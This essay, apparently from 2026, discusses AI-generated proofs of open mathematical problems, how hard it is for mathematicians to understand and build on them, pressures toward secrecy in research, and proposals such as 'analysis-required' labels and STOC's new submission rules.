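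Calegari gives a good example of what a bare certificate would leave out. The sum of one over each cube, 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + ..., is about 1.202, and Roger Apéry proved in the 1970s that it cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. Calegari writes that this proof has inspired him for over 30 years because it hints at a deeper theory that nobody has yet found. The conclusion matters much less to him. If Apéry had left only Lean code, mathematicians would know the result but might have missed the hints.

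The distinction is sound, but it doesn't quite show that AI failed to solve the problem. Whether a proof is intelligible depends on its readers and can change. De Toffoli and Duede published their post four days after OpenAI's announcement. By the end of November, two mathematicians in Shanghai had explained the proof and simplified it. Their work brought OpenAI's unchanged proof much closer to being a solution in De Toffoli and Duede's sense.

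The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) take a harsher view in *The Industrialization of Noise*. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and generalising its proof. They now call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution" because it uses up the limited attention that process depends on. Their worry about attention is reasonable, but their account of belief looks dated after the Riemann proof, which people had good reason to believe even when hardly anyone could explain it.

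An unread proof can also be useful. The Riemann proof may settle Artin's conjecture even if nobody understands it. That would solve an existing problem, but an answer alone can occasionally raise a new one, as when Aaronson and Kuperberg's lookup table turned out to exist and people could start asking how to build it. More often, the new problem comes from an idea inside the proof.

### Henry Cohn's argument about debt

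Programmers speak of technical debt when a team writes code that works but is hard to read or change. This saves time now but creates extra work later. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) applies the term to machine proofs. He starts from the claim that understanding gives mathematical knowledge its value. Answers alone are less useful than they seem, because people who lack understanding can't tell which question they need to ask.

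Cohn thinks nobody can understand an idea passively, however good the teacher or the book. A person has to question the idea and reconstruct it, which is why courses include problems and doctoral students write dissertations. So writing down a discovery isn't enough to pass it on to everyone else. The author has to do a great deal of work to make it useful to others, and the readers then have to master it.

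Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. Cohn supposes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, but other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, and it has had much less influence than a proof of that conjecture should.

Cohn sees lists of open problems as part of an exchange. The person who publishes a problem gives others a promising line of work. Whoever solves it helps the community absorb the solution and, if possible, poses further problems. Cohn tried for years to solve a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, winning a Fields Medal. He thinks even he gained from this, because her solution opened up lines of work he could contribute to.

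Current AI models upset this exchange because they are much better at solving problems than at explaining solutions. Cohn calls much of their output "math slop" because it is full of elaborate calculations and needless complications, even when it is correct and contains new ideas. Mathematicians get little credit for cleaning it up, although he expects that to change. On this argument, the debt is the explanation that the solver left undone, which has to be supplied by people other than those who took credit for the solution.

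Several of OpenAI's October papers rely on others from the same release. This may be the start of something like technical debt in software, which grows when programmers build on code that nobody has cleaned up.

Human mathematicians have also produced proofs that needed rewriting. The proof classifying the finite simple groups was so long and scattered that Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a revised one. Calegari wants similar efforts for the October papers. The speed is new, though, because group theorists produced their proof over decades and OpenAI published 372 results in a day.

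### Reading the October manuscripts

Dana Moshkovitz was among the people best prepared to read OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In messages she sent to Aaronson on the evening of the release, which he published, she said the paper was impossible to read without AI help. It relied on earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results, and many of its citations were irrelevant. To learn what one key component of the proof guaranteed, she asked OpenAI's Astra model, which pieced the statement together from claims throughout the paper.

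Calegari asks how a group theorist in 1970 would have felt to find smudged copies of the whole classification of finite simple groups scattered over the office floor. He and Moshkovitz both complain about the citations. Good citations are a courtesy, but they also let readers see where an idea came from and where else people have used it, which is where someone would look for the next problem.

OpenAI could have helped by showing how its model found the proofs. According to Leech and colleagues, it published the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten results, less than 3 per cent of the total. For the rest, a reader who wonders why a proof avoids some simpler approach can't tell whether the model tried it.

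The results were useful despite the poor writing. Four papers in the release cite the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues link to another that builds on it. On the evening of the day the Unique Games Conjecture was proved, Moshkovitz already had a related open question. The proof depends on a strange new code, but she suspects that there may be another proof using the half-space code, which she considers natural.

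### What people did with the unit-distance disproof

OpenAI's unit-distance result had a much better start in May. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), written by the nine outside mathematicians who checked the result, gives a proof of about four pages along with their reflections. The original text was also easier to read than the October papers because people at OpenAI had used Codex to improve the model's exposition.

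The idea is quite clear in the short proof. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by its mirror image gives (3 + 4i)/5, a number of length exactly 1, so moving a point by this amount gives a second point at distance 1 from the first. In a larger number system, an ordinary prime can split into many pairs of mirror-image factors. If there are f pairs and we take k factors from each, divided between the two mirror images in any way, there are k + 1 choices for each pair and (k + 1)^f in all, which leads to a huge number of moves of length 1. Larger systems also bring losses, but Golod–Shafarevich theory provides systems in which these amount to a fixed factor per pair, however large k is, so the gains exceed the losses if k is large enough.

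The model's proof used many ordinary primes, with k = 1 for each pair, and had to balance the number of primes against the losses. Will Sawin read the proof and realised that one ordinary prime, such as 101, is enough if k is large. This simpler argument gives an excess in the exponent of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, far below the 0.014 that Sawin obtained separately.

Thomas Bloom asks whether a machine proof has taught us something new about the problem. For this one, his answer is "a moderated yes". Number theory turns out to have much more to offer discrete geometry than people suspected, and he expects number theorists to examine other problems in the field. But the construction introduces no powerful new geometric tool, whereas a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed one. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, so that release may contain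 more new tools, if people can read it.

New work on unit distances began at once. On 21 May, the day after the announcement, a MathOverflow user named Mixon asked what the true exponent is. We now know it lies between about 1.014 and 4/3. Six days later, Senger (2026) posted *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, an unfinished attempt to show that 4/3 is too high, because the disproof had caused an "upsurge in interest". In June, Emmerich's *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) addressed the lower bound, and *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026) presented a computer search for good arrangements of points.

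The solution replaced one open problem with at least one other within a day. It is less clear whether the new problem is as fruitful. Raising 0.014 slightly through better calculation may teach people little, while lowering 4/3 could well require the geometric tools that Bloom found lacking in the disproof.

### Why one proof was easier to absorb than the other

OpenAI's model produced both the unit-distance disproof and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and experts reacted to both around the time of release.

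| | Unit distances | Unique Games Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 May, alone | 6 October, with results on 371 other problems |
| Kind of result | Counterexample | Proof |
| Main ingredients | Number theory known since the 1960s | A new code with a recursive construction |
| Check | Outside mathematicians | Lean |
| State of understanding | Four-page human version at release | Expert unable to read it without AI that evening |

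Moshkovitz knew her problem better than some of the nine knew theirs, so a lack of expertise does not explain the difference. Daniel Litt had little experience with unit distances before he saw the solution, but he and several of his co-authors knew the number theory in it. The model had just invented the new code, so nobody could have known it beforehand.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, measures the difficulty of a proof roughly by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He thinks the hints for the unit distance proof would be fairly short, and would include looking for a counterexample and trying number systems of growing size. An experiment with another AI system supports him. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working on the problem without internet access, had a 22-page draft after 15 rounds with the same central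 design as OpenAI's proof. A proof that takes few hints to find should also be fairly easy to explain, because the hints are most of the explanation. Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games code as "alien craziness" suggests that the hints for that proof would be much longer.

If this is right, people will find it hardest to extract ideas from the most original machine proofs, even though they could probably learn the most from them. Preparation also mattered, and a laboratory has more control over that. In May, OpenAI gave one result to nine people before publishing it, but in October it left everyone to sort out hundreds of results at once.

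### The minimum spanning tree

Khanna, Putterman and Song got their main ideas from AI but did the explaining before they published. In November they solved the minimum spanning tree problem. Otakar Borůvka had described a method for it in 1926, which first connects every point to another by its cheapest link. This joins the points into groups, and the method then connects each group to another by its cheapest link, repeating until only one group is left. Every round at least halves the number of groups, so a million points need at most 20 rounds. But each round goes through the links again, and computer scientists wanted a method that needs only a fixed amount of work per link.

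David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found one in the 1990s that uses random choices. Their method solves the problem for a random half of the links and uses the result to rule out links that cannot belong to the tree. The best known method without random choices took longer by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which never exceeds about 4 for any network that a computer could store. Aaronson describes that running time as ridiculously close to what people wanted.

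Removing it therefore has almost no practical use. People cared because they wanted to know whether random choices are needed. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that they proved to be as fast as any that works by comparing weights, but they could not say how fast that is. If the new algorithm also works by comparing weights, as is usual for this problem, the 2002 method must be just as fast up to a constant factor, and computer scientists have had the algorithm they wanted for 24 years without knowing it.

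*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) and *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) both cited Khanna, Putterman and Song's *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) before the end of November. A citation can be a passing mention, so this is weak evidence that the ideas have spread. The shortest-path paper acknowledges that two OpenAI models helped with some of its proofs and with the writing, so AI is contributing to the follow-up work too.

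A specialist's involvement is not enough to make a proof readable. Alpöge guided Claude to the Riemann proof, and its logic was almost perfect, but it ran to 250,000 pages. No colleague could read it from beginning to end, and nobody could have simplified it in a few weeks.

### Eighty days with the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript has 166 pages, according to the reference list in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), the second half of Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren's exposition. Their simplified proof followed on 27 November, 80 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's 10,000 agents had found the original in 88 hours. Lei and Ren took about 20 times as long to understand it well enough to improve it, although there were only two of them.

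Lei and Ren take two ideas from OpenAI's proof. They use two families of pulses, and they change the flow in one region without disturbing it elsewhere, which works as long as five quantities computed from the flow keep their values. They also improve on the original by estimating the force for every background flow that meets certain conditions, so someone working with another such flow could reuse the estimate.

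As the breakdown approaches, the speed in OpenAI's flow grows slightly faster than one over the square root of the time remaining. In the unforced flow that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced, it grows at that rate. The outside force in Lei and Ren's version can be made arbitrarily small, so their paper also raises the new question of whether the faster kind of breakdown can happen without any force.

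James Maynard described in September how hard it was to learn from this proof, but it was too early then to conclude that nothing could be learned from it.

### If AI writes the explanations

People may not have to do this work for much longer. Astra has already helped Moshkovitz work through a paper that another OpenAI model wrote. The mathematician Idrissi writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that he regularly asks models to explain mathematics that is new to him, though he still has to supervise them closely. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find mistakes in it and then reads it critically himself.

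Better explanations would answer much of the complaint about slop, but they would have to do more than tidy the prose. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a theorem of his that was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. Sawin did something similar when he simplified an AI's unit-distance proof by replacing many primes with one. Even a perfect line-by-line explanation of the original proof would not have supplied that simplification.

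Even if AI learns to do this as well, Cohn's point about passive learning would still apply, because readers have to work through even an excellent explanation. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates a productivity gain of about 50 per cent from using AI, and notes that the need to understand the result limits how much faster anyone can go. If understanding takes a fifth of a mathematician's time and AI does everything else instantly, she can work at most five times as fast. That would be a large improvement, but she still could not keep up with models that solve a problem in three hours.

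On the other hand, Cohn's own examples weaken the case for keeping problems unsolved. Teachers set problems whose answers they already know, and students still learn from them. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that we should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, rather than keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. A doctoral student could learn a lot by finding a readable proof of the Unique Games theorem. She would know the theorem is true and could not be the first to prove it, but she would still have to think for herself.

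Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT want mathematicians to interpret and synthesise what AI produces (*Mathematics of the Future*, 2026), and they expect this work to become a large part of the profession. Braverman adds that a machine cannot decide what matters to us, and that mathematicians can do so credibly only if plenty of them are still doing mathematics.

Good machine explanations could ease or worsen the shortage Tao warned about. They would let people see the next question sooner, which should increase the number of new problems per solution. But a model that can explain a proof well enough to reveal the next question can probably try to answer it right away. The explanations would then make proofs readable but leave students competing with the model to solve the new problems.

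### What to look for by the end of 2027

In the example where AI solved 936 problems a year, each solution had to lead to about 0.79 new fruitful problems to keep the stock steady. At that rate, the 234 problems that OpenAI fully solved in October would have to lead to about 185 new ones. After a year, specialists could take a random sample of 40 of these solutions and count the resulting problems that they would be glad to give a student, though nobody can be certain by then which problems are fruitful. A count of about 32 would support Tao's critics, while a count of five would suggest that he is right.

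The specialists would have to judge the quality of follow-up questions, because anyone can produce them in bulk. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, illustrates this by inventing the "Goedecke set", the whole numbers whose digits add up to a prime, and asking who cares. The specialists should also count papers that use a proof's method separately from those that use only its theorem, since one can use a theorem without understanding its proof.

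A low number would mean more if human solutions did better over the same period. Gowers points to Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of the distinct-distances problem, which is closely related to the unit-distance problem. Their solution introduced tools that led to the solution of many other problems. Comparing the machine results with a sample of human ones, each a year after publication, would show whether machine proofs are less productive or whether most proofs take longer than a year to lead to further work.

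If somebody turns the Riemann proof into a text that a graduate course could cover, that would show that people can understand a machine proof even when it is very long and strange. The same goes for Unique Games if Moshkovitz or someone else finds the more natural proof she suspects exists. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on its results, so if these proofs are still opaque afterward, a lack of money is unlikely to be the reason.

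## Whether the race makes mathematicians keep problems to themselves

Specialists can count the new problems a solution leads to only if the people who think of them make them public. In September 2026, Tao warned that researchers might stop sharing promising directions, which would "reverse centuries of traditions of open science".

Mathematicians are used to sharing unfinished work. Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician at Northwestern University, has spent much of the past decade talking to scientists in other fields, and writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians will explain the full outline of an approach to a visitor they have just met. He suspects that this openness lasted partly because turning even a full outline into a proof took enormous effort. A listener who wanted to take the idea would have needed months or years, and the speaker had a head start,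 but AI weakens that protection.

Mathematicians have not always shared their work freely. *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026) contrasts a past of friendly competition and free exchange with a future of greed, but Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years and told almost nobody. His secrecy became famous because it was so unusual. If Tao is right, a student with an ordinary project may now have good reason to keep it secret too.

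### A student with a two-year project

Suppose a doctoral student has an idea for solving a problem and expects to need two years to carry it out. If she works alone, she has a 50 per cent chance of success. If she talks about the idea at seminars, people will point out obstacles and suggest methods, which raises her chance to 70 per cent. But somebody who hears about it may give the idea to a strong model that solves the problem in days. Call the chance of this q, and suppose she gets nothing if it happens. Her chance of solving the problem first is then 50 per cent if she keeps quiet and 70 × (1 − q) per cent if she talks.

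| Chance that someone overtakes her because she talked (q) | Her chance if she talks | Her chance if she keeps quiet | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69% | 50% | Talk |
| 20% | 56% | 50% | Talk |
| 29% | 50% | 50% | About equal |
| 50% | 35% | 50% | Keep quiet |

When a rival also needed two years, q was small, so she had good reason to talk. Silence becomes the better choice once q rises above about 29 per cent, so it can be better even if she thinks that probably nobody will take her idea.

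AI can also reduce what a mathematician loses by keeping a problem to herself. If a model gives her much of the criticism she would have got at a seminar, her chance of solving it alone might rise to 65 per cent. Talking would then be worth it only if q were below about 7 per cent.

A laboratory may also solve her problem without hearing of her, because the problem was on a list. If the chance of that is 60 per cent, her chance of success is 20 per cent if she keeps quiet and, with q at 20 per cent, 22 per cent if she talks. Keeping quiet does not reduce this risk, but she may decide not to start the project at all. *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026) describes a student who no longer felt like putting in any effort, and undergraduate researchers who now prefer industry to a doctorate. *What should we tell our students?* (Lozano-Robledo, 2026) advises students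 to "keep calm and carry on studying math", in reply to an undergraduate who had once wanted an academic career.

### The projects that OpenAI overtook in October

In his interview of 15 October, Tao said that OpenAI's release had disrupted some junior researchers' projects. According to EconoTimes, mathematicians working on overlapping problems had received no advance notice. *Why One of the World’s Greatest Mathematicians Is on a ‘War Footing’* (Bumiller, 2026) reports that some mathematicians had been close to solving problems they had worked on for years. Tao told Bumiller that AI is less of a threat to senior academics like himself than to people starting out.

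We cannot tell whether keeping quiet would have protected these researchers without knowing how their problems reached OpenAI. EconoTimes does not report this, or how many projects were disrupted. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians whose reactions Proofs and Prompts collected that week, complained that OpenAI had not shared how it selected its problems.

OpenAI needed no leak to find the famous problems. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor, looked at the group theory results and recognised almost all the major open problems in the field. Wilton named more than ten solved problems that he cared about, including the Cannon conjecture and the Boone–Higman conjecture, which had both been in print for decades. A student's project is usually less famous, but it often starts from a question in somebody's paper, and OpenAI could have found the question there too. If it did, the release overtook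 students whether or not they had told anyone about their projects.

The October release therefore shows that students can lose projects to AI, but it is weak evidence that keeping the problems secret would have prevented this. Secrecy would better protect a question that a student has thought of herself, because it isn't on anyone's list until she publishes it. Tao worries that mathematicians will keep such questions to themselves, which would leave others with fewer fruitful problems to work on.

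### Talks, rumours and software

A mathematician may fear that someone will use an idea from her talk, that a rumour will prompt a rival effort, or that a company will learn from what she types into its product. The evidence for each fear is different, and so is the sensible response, though people often treat them as one.

The evidence about talks and published outlines consists mostly of worries. Auffinger has seen trainees post rushed papers because they feared that others could quickly carry out strategies outlined in earlier work, but he does not name a project lost this way. The fear is still reasonable. OpenAI's average October result took only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, so one listener with access to a comparable model could finish other people's projects before they do.

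Tristan Buckmaster expects such access to spread. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026), he compares the present to 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The public could not use Deep Blue, but a phone now plays much better chess. Buckmaster finds this encouraging because chess engines gave players all over the world access to high-level preparation. But wider access would also mean that anyone at a student's talk could overtake her, not only OpenAI or Anthropic.

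There is one well-documented case of a rumour setting off a rival effort, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run in September. Alpöge and Buckmaster had kept their work private, which did not stop the rumour and left other people unable to correct it. Publishing their result about the Euler equations as soon as Lean had checked it might have protected them better. In November they rushed out their proof for the unforced problem because they felt they could not risk waiting. So fear of rumours can make mathematicians publish too early as well as talk too little.

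The fear about software stems from the pair's drafts in Codex, because OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from their sessions had helped improve its models. Buckmaster now makes the much broader charge that AI companies "strip mine our data", including unpublished work, private notes and grant applications. He writes that they also have a conflict of interest, because they compete with their own customers through internal models that those customers cannot use.

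He is right about the conflict of interest, which exists even if no company ever misuses a draft. The charge of strip-mining goes further than the known facts about his own case, where OpenAI conceded a possible influence and nobody has shown an actual one. But a customer would find it very hard to show that a company had used their work. Wu had tried many times to settle a famous question about an infinite group, Thompson's group F, with ChatGPT before OpenAI's internal model settled it. There is no sign that those chats helped, and the model could have found the question in any number of papers, but if they had helped, Wu would have had no way of knowing.

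A mathematician who fears this can keep talking to colleagues, but she has to stop using the products or find a supplier she trusts. If she has stopped going to seminars and asks a model for criticism instead, she has swapped one risk for another.

### Who has stopped sharing

The clearest direct evidence of secrecy comes from Auffinger, who wrote on 22 September that colleagues had recently told him they would no longer post on arXiv, the website where mathematicians share papers before journals publish them. He had also begun advising his students to be more careful about sharing work in progress. This is better evidence than a prediction because he is describing his own behavior, but it covers one mathematician's acquaintances over a few weeks, and he doesn't say how many of them have stopped sharing their work.

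Auffinger fears that mathematics will become more like biology. New tools such as CRISPR, a gene-editing method, let biologists do things that were impossible a few years earlier. They also produce precious data, and laboratories often share nothing until the final product is complete. Biologists have sometimes made deliberate efforts to share data sooner. Under the Bermuda Principles, which date from the Human Genome Project, researchers were supposed to make DNA sequences public quickly. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement was meant to ensure that the people who produced the data got proper recognition, and it gave responsibilities to data users and funding agencies.

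Auffinger does not know what the mathematical equivalent would be. It may be harder to design, because many laboratories can use the same DNA sequence for different purposes, while an outline of a proof often leads to only one important paper. Whoever finishes that paper first leaves much less for the person who wrote the outline.

Mathematicians had this worry before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, written under the name tasmin, Caltech graduate student Tasmin Chu predicted that some people would rush out weaker papers and others would develop a theory entirely alone before releasing a 100-page monograph. Auffinger's trainees fit the first prediction. The second will take longer to confirm because a monograph begun this autumn is probably still unfinished.

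Chu also drafted the open letter against the Caltech Mathathon, the student event at which teams were to work on open problems with AI. The idea for the event began in August, when a 19-year-old student, Caiman Moreno-Earle, suggested that a few friends lock themselves in a basement with AI for 40 hours. According to Quanta Magazine, the signatories feared that AI companies would take credit for talented undergraduates' work, and they expected a flood of poor mathematics.

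The new format has teams look for new proofs of old results, and the organisers planned to publish the list of problems. Brian Zhao, one of the organisers, began collecting proofs that are long and hard to understand. One runs to more than 250 pages and fills a whole 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. The organisers can safely publish the list because everyone already knows that the theorems are true. Someone might still find a better proof before the students do, but other mathematicians found the first proofs long ago.

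Tao made a similar choice on 20 October, when he shared a research direction of his own in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026). He invited people to use AI to explore the new arguments against Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros, very close to 1, of functions related to the zeta function. OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof has ruled out such zeros. Tao proposed exploring the arguments through the tenth discriminant problem, which is about unique factorisation. Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, but among numbers of the form a + b√−5, the number 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Factorisation stays unique in nine of the number systems built in this way from the square root of a negative number, and the problem asks whether there is a tenth. Mathematicians had ruled that out by the end of the 1960s.

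So neither Tao nor the Mathathon's organisers were risking an unsolved problem of their own. Both cases show that mathematicians are still willing to work in public, but they are weaker evidence that a student with a new idea for an unsolved problem would share it.

Other mathematicians have shared questions that are still open. For instance, Dana Moshkovitz's hunch about a more natural proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is on her husband's blog. According to Harvard CMSA, the 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard in October recommended more sharing, including connected repositories of mathematics and large collaborations with better ways to track progress. Avigad finds the responses on mathematicians' blogs generally positive and encouraging. But blogs are poor evidence about secrecy, because mathematicians who keep problems to themselves are unlikely to post about it.

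A survey could ask mathematicians anonymously whether they keep problems to themselves, but AGMAI's September survey covered the laboratories' habits, not the mathematicians' own. Counting new papers would not settle the question, because rushed papers raise the total and withheld ones lower it. It would be more useful to ask supervisors what they tell students now and what they told them a year ago, and to ask seminar organisers how many speakers still present unfinished work.

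### What the laboratories have promised

When OpenAI announced on 21 September that its model had solved more than 100 problems, it said it wanted to help mathematicians prepare, but it did not release the solutions for another 15 days. Until then, a student could not tell whether the model had already solved the problem she was working on. OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group, as it had said it would, but according to Tao, the people working on the same problems got no warning in October.

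In its announcement of 6 October, OpenAI promised better papers and said it would update its standards for announcing major results. The announcement contains no promise to warn researchers in future or to wait before publishing, and it does not mention customers' data. On 23 November, OpenAI released its proof of Valiant's conjecture hours after Anthropic's, with little sign of a waiting period.

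OpenAI's main public statement on user data is still its September reply to Buckmaster, in which it said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. That statement covers only one past project. A promise never to train a mathematical model on customers' unpublished proofs would be more useful to a student deciding whether to use Codex, especially if an outside auditor could check it.

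OpenAI has been more willing to promise money. EconoTimes reports that it pledged $5 million to support mathematicians who review AI-generated research. That is about $13,400 for each of the 372 October results. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are also due to give AI tools and computing to researchers who receive foundation support. But neither company stayed on as a sponsor of the Mathathon. Anthropic does not appear to have promised researchers a waiting period or advance warning either.

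Even a company that wanted to warn mathematicians before publishing a solution would find it difficult. OpenAI could write to everyone who had recently published or spoken about the problem, but not to a student who had kept her project secret. The more mathematicians hide their work, the more often a laboratory will solve a problem without knowing that someone else was working on it.

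## Proposals to change what earns credit

Students hide promising problems and laboratories hurry to solve them largely because most of the credit for a result goes to whoever proves it first. Several mathematicians and computer scientists want to change this, and some conferences and departments already have rules consistent with that goal.

### A race for insights

On 5 September, Tao suggested that AI companies compete to be first to find new mathematical insights instead of solutions. His one-sentence post gives no rules. In a workable version, a company would publish an idea in a form that others could use, and a panel of mathematicians would decide whether it was new and worth having.

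An insight race can reward useful work that leaves a problem unsolved. A model that fails to prove a conjecture may still find a trick that works elsewhere, but at present a company gains little by publishing it. An insight race would also give OpenAI a reason to study its own solutions and be the first to notice connections between them. As it was, Roman Sauer noticed, by reading OpenAI's October solutions, that two of them used the same trick on very distant problems.

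The contest would be easy to game. A company could keep solving famous problems and enter the key step of each proof as its insight, which would use up as many problems as before. It could also submit hundreds of small observations, so the panel would have to limit entries. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have taken up the idea, although they might have many insights to enter if Sahai is right that AI already produces beautiful new ideas.

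### The analysis-required label

Tao's other proposal is that whoever poses a problem, or keeps a list of them, could mark it "analysis-required". A correct answer to such a problem would earn little credit without an explanation that improves understanding of related problems. Tao compares this to food banks that stopped accepting food just because it was edible. A food bank with empty shelves might accept any edible donation, but one with too many donations has to use volunteers' time to sort them, and can reasonably ask donors for food people will eat.

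The label follows from Tao's argument that good problems are running short. It would not stop anyone from solving a problem, but if a company published 200 pages of unexplained proof, a student who had spent a year on the problem could still earn most of the credit by explaining the answer.

Tao does not spell out what counts as enough analysis. For OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, a submission that deserved full credit might have to contain the following:

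1. A complete, checked proof that the conjecture is false. A bare answer stops here.
2. An explanation of why adding more primes to Erdős's grid soon stops helping.
3. An explanation of how larger number systems get round this.
4. An account of what the proof can do without, such as all but one of the ordinary primes in the model's construction.
5. Consequences for nearby problems, including those that the method cannot help with. For example, it cannot do much for the distinct-distances problem, which asks how few different distances n points can have. Guth and Katz proved that there are always at least about n/log n, and Erdős's grid already comes close to that.
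6. The source of each idea, and the approaches that the model tried without success.

OpenAI's May paper met the first requirement, and the companion paper by nine outside mathematicians met much of the rest. Under the label, OpenAI would have earned credit for bringing them in, and the October release, which had no such companion, would have earned far less. But as the May example also shows, the people best able to judge an analysis are often the ones a company would ask to write it, so somebody else would have to decide whether it was good enough.

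A company could also ignore the label. OpenAI wants the public to see how fast AI is advancing, and a headline about an 80-year-old problem serves that aim whether or not mathematicians award full credit. The label would work better if journalists noticed it, because they could then report that a company had met only half of the stated conditions. That is easier to explain to readers than a complaint about exposition.

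Someone also has to attach the label, and since Erdős is dead, the people who run problem lists could do it for him. Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, describes a new list of applied mathematics problems that gives each problem's precise statement, motivation and references. This is a good start, because anyone who writes down why a problem matters has already said roughly what an analysis should explain.

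### Making companies publish their failures

The sixth requirement in the list, an account of what did not work, is also a separate proposal. In his September thread, Tao objected to companies' "refusal" to disclose negative results and methods, which makes it harder to see any limits to what AI can do.

A total is not enough to reveal such a limit. OpenAI's October figures show how many problems produced nothing to publish, but the company does not seem to have said which ones. A useful report would list each problem, how much computing it received, and the furthest point any attempt reached. Suppose a model failed on 60 problems in graph theory and 50 of the failures broke down at the same kind of step. Mathematicians could then investigate whether there is an underlying reason that step is hard.

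The obvious way to cheat is to choose the failures after the fact. A company could leave out embarrassing ones, or add hopeless problems to make the frontier look further away. To deal with a similar problem, leading medical journals have refused since 2005 to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to bury a bad result. A laboratory could likewise give its list of problems to an outside body before a run and report on all of them afterwards. Journals would have less power here than in medicine, since OpenAI published its October results on its own GitHub page and still got wide attention.

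OpenAI partly adopted this proposal in October, and Anthropic had disclosed its failure on the Riemann hypothesis in August. Neither step has yet revealed the kind of limit Tao wants.

### Credit for explaining

Sanderson wants academics to reward what he calls "motivated explanations" much as they have rewarded proofs of open problems. By this he means work that mainly answers the question of how anyone would think of an idea. He is not asking for credit for popularisation, and he admits that a man who makes mathematics videos for a living may look self-interested. (His own income comes from outside academia.)

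A proof usually begins with definitions, whereas a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has met the difficulty it addresses. The author may start with a simple but wrong idea, see where it fails, repair it, and find the next failure. For example, a proof of the unit-distance result can open with a tower of number systems. A motivated explanation would begin with Erdős's grid, let the reader try to improve it and get stuck, and only then raise the question of whether there are numbers that behave better than the Gaussian integers. It would also explain why the theorem was the right one to ask about.

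Some mathematicians already do this work, but they often need to be famous first. Sanderson's example is the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce their fields. Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for roughly five years editing it, and has said that his Fields Medal made him feel freer to do so. A postdoctoral researcher who did the same would probably need to find another career.

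The proposal would change this only if hiring committees, journals and funders gave credit for explanations. The Harvard CMSA report supports this and calls turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics an important contribution. It also suggests that a paper using a result should cite whichever reference will help the reader most, even if that isn't the first proof. Committees that look at citations would then see the value of a good explanation without adopting a new measure.

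*oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invites students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite OpenAI's papers and complete their citations, with volunteer reviewers for each field. A student who joins now is taking a chance, though, because she doesn't know whether a hiring committee will value the work.

Not everyone would give her credit. In August, *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposed that committees subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and reward what remains, such as choosing the problem, finding a decisive reformulation or creating a concept. This rule would keep credit for people, but it would also make a paper's value depend on what AI tools can do when somebody reads it, so a proof could deserve credit in May and none by October. The Harvard report instead recommends that mathematicians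 value independent proofs and partial progress even when AI-generated work overlaps with them.

### The STOC experiment

The boldest changes so far come from theoretical computer science. STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is one of the field's two leading conferences, and a paper there can make a young researcher's career. Its 99-member programme committee adopted new rules for 2027 after what it describes as intense debates. STOC's explanation is that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it.

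Each author may appear on at most five submissions. All submissions are public and carry their authors' names. This is meant to discourage unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. Authors may also use AI but must disclose any substantial use. Under the STOC call for papers, every listed author must also be human.

Each submission also needs a video, which helps the committee decide which papers to accept. STOC has asked authors for videos since 2020 (Huiberts, 2026, *The STOC Video*), but the earlier ones were for people who wanted to see the talks. The STOC instructions require an author to appear on screen and explain the work for 20 to 30 minutes. AI may help prepare the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A paper without a video counts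 as withdrawn.

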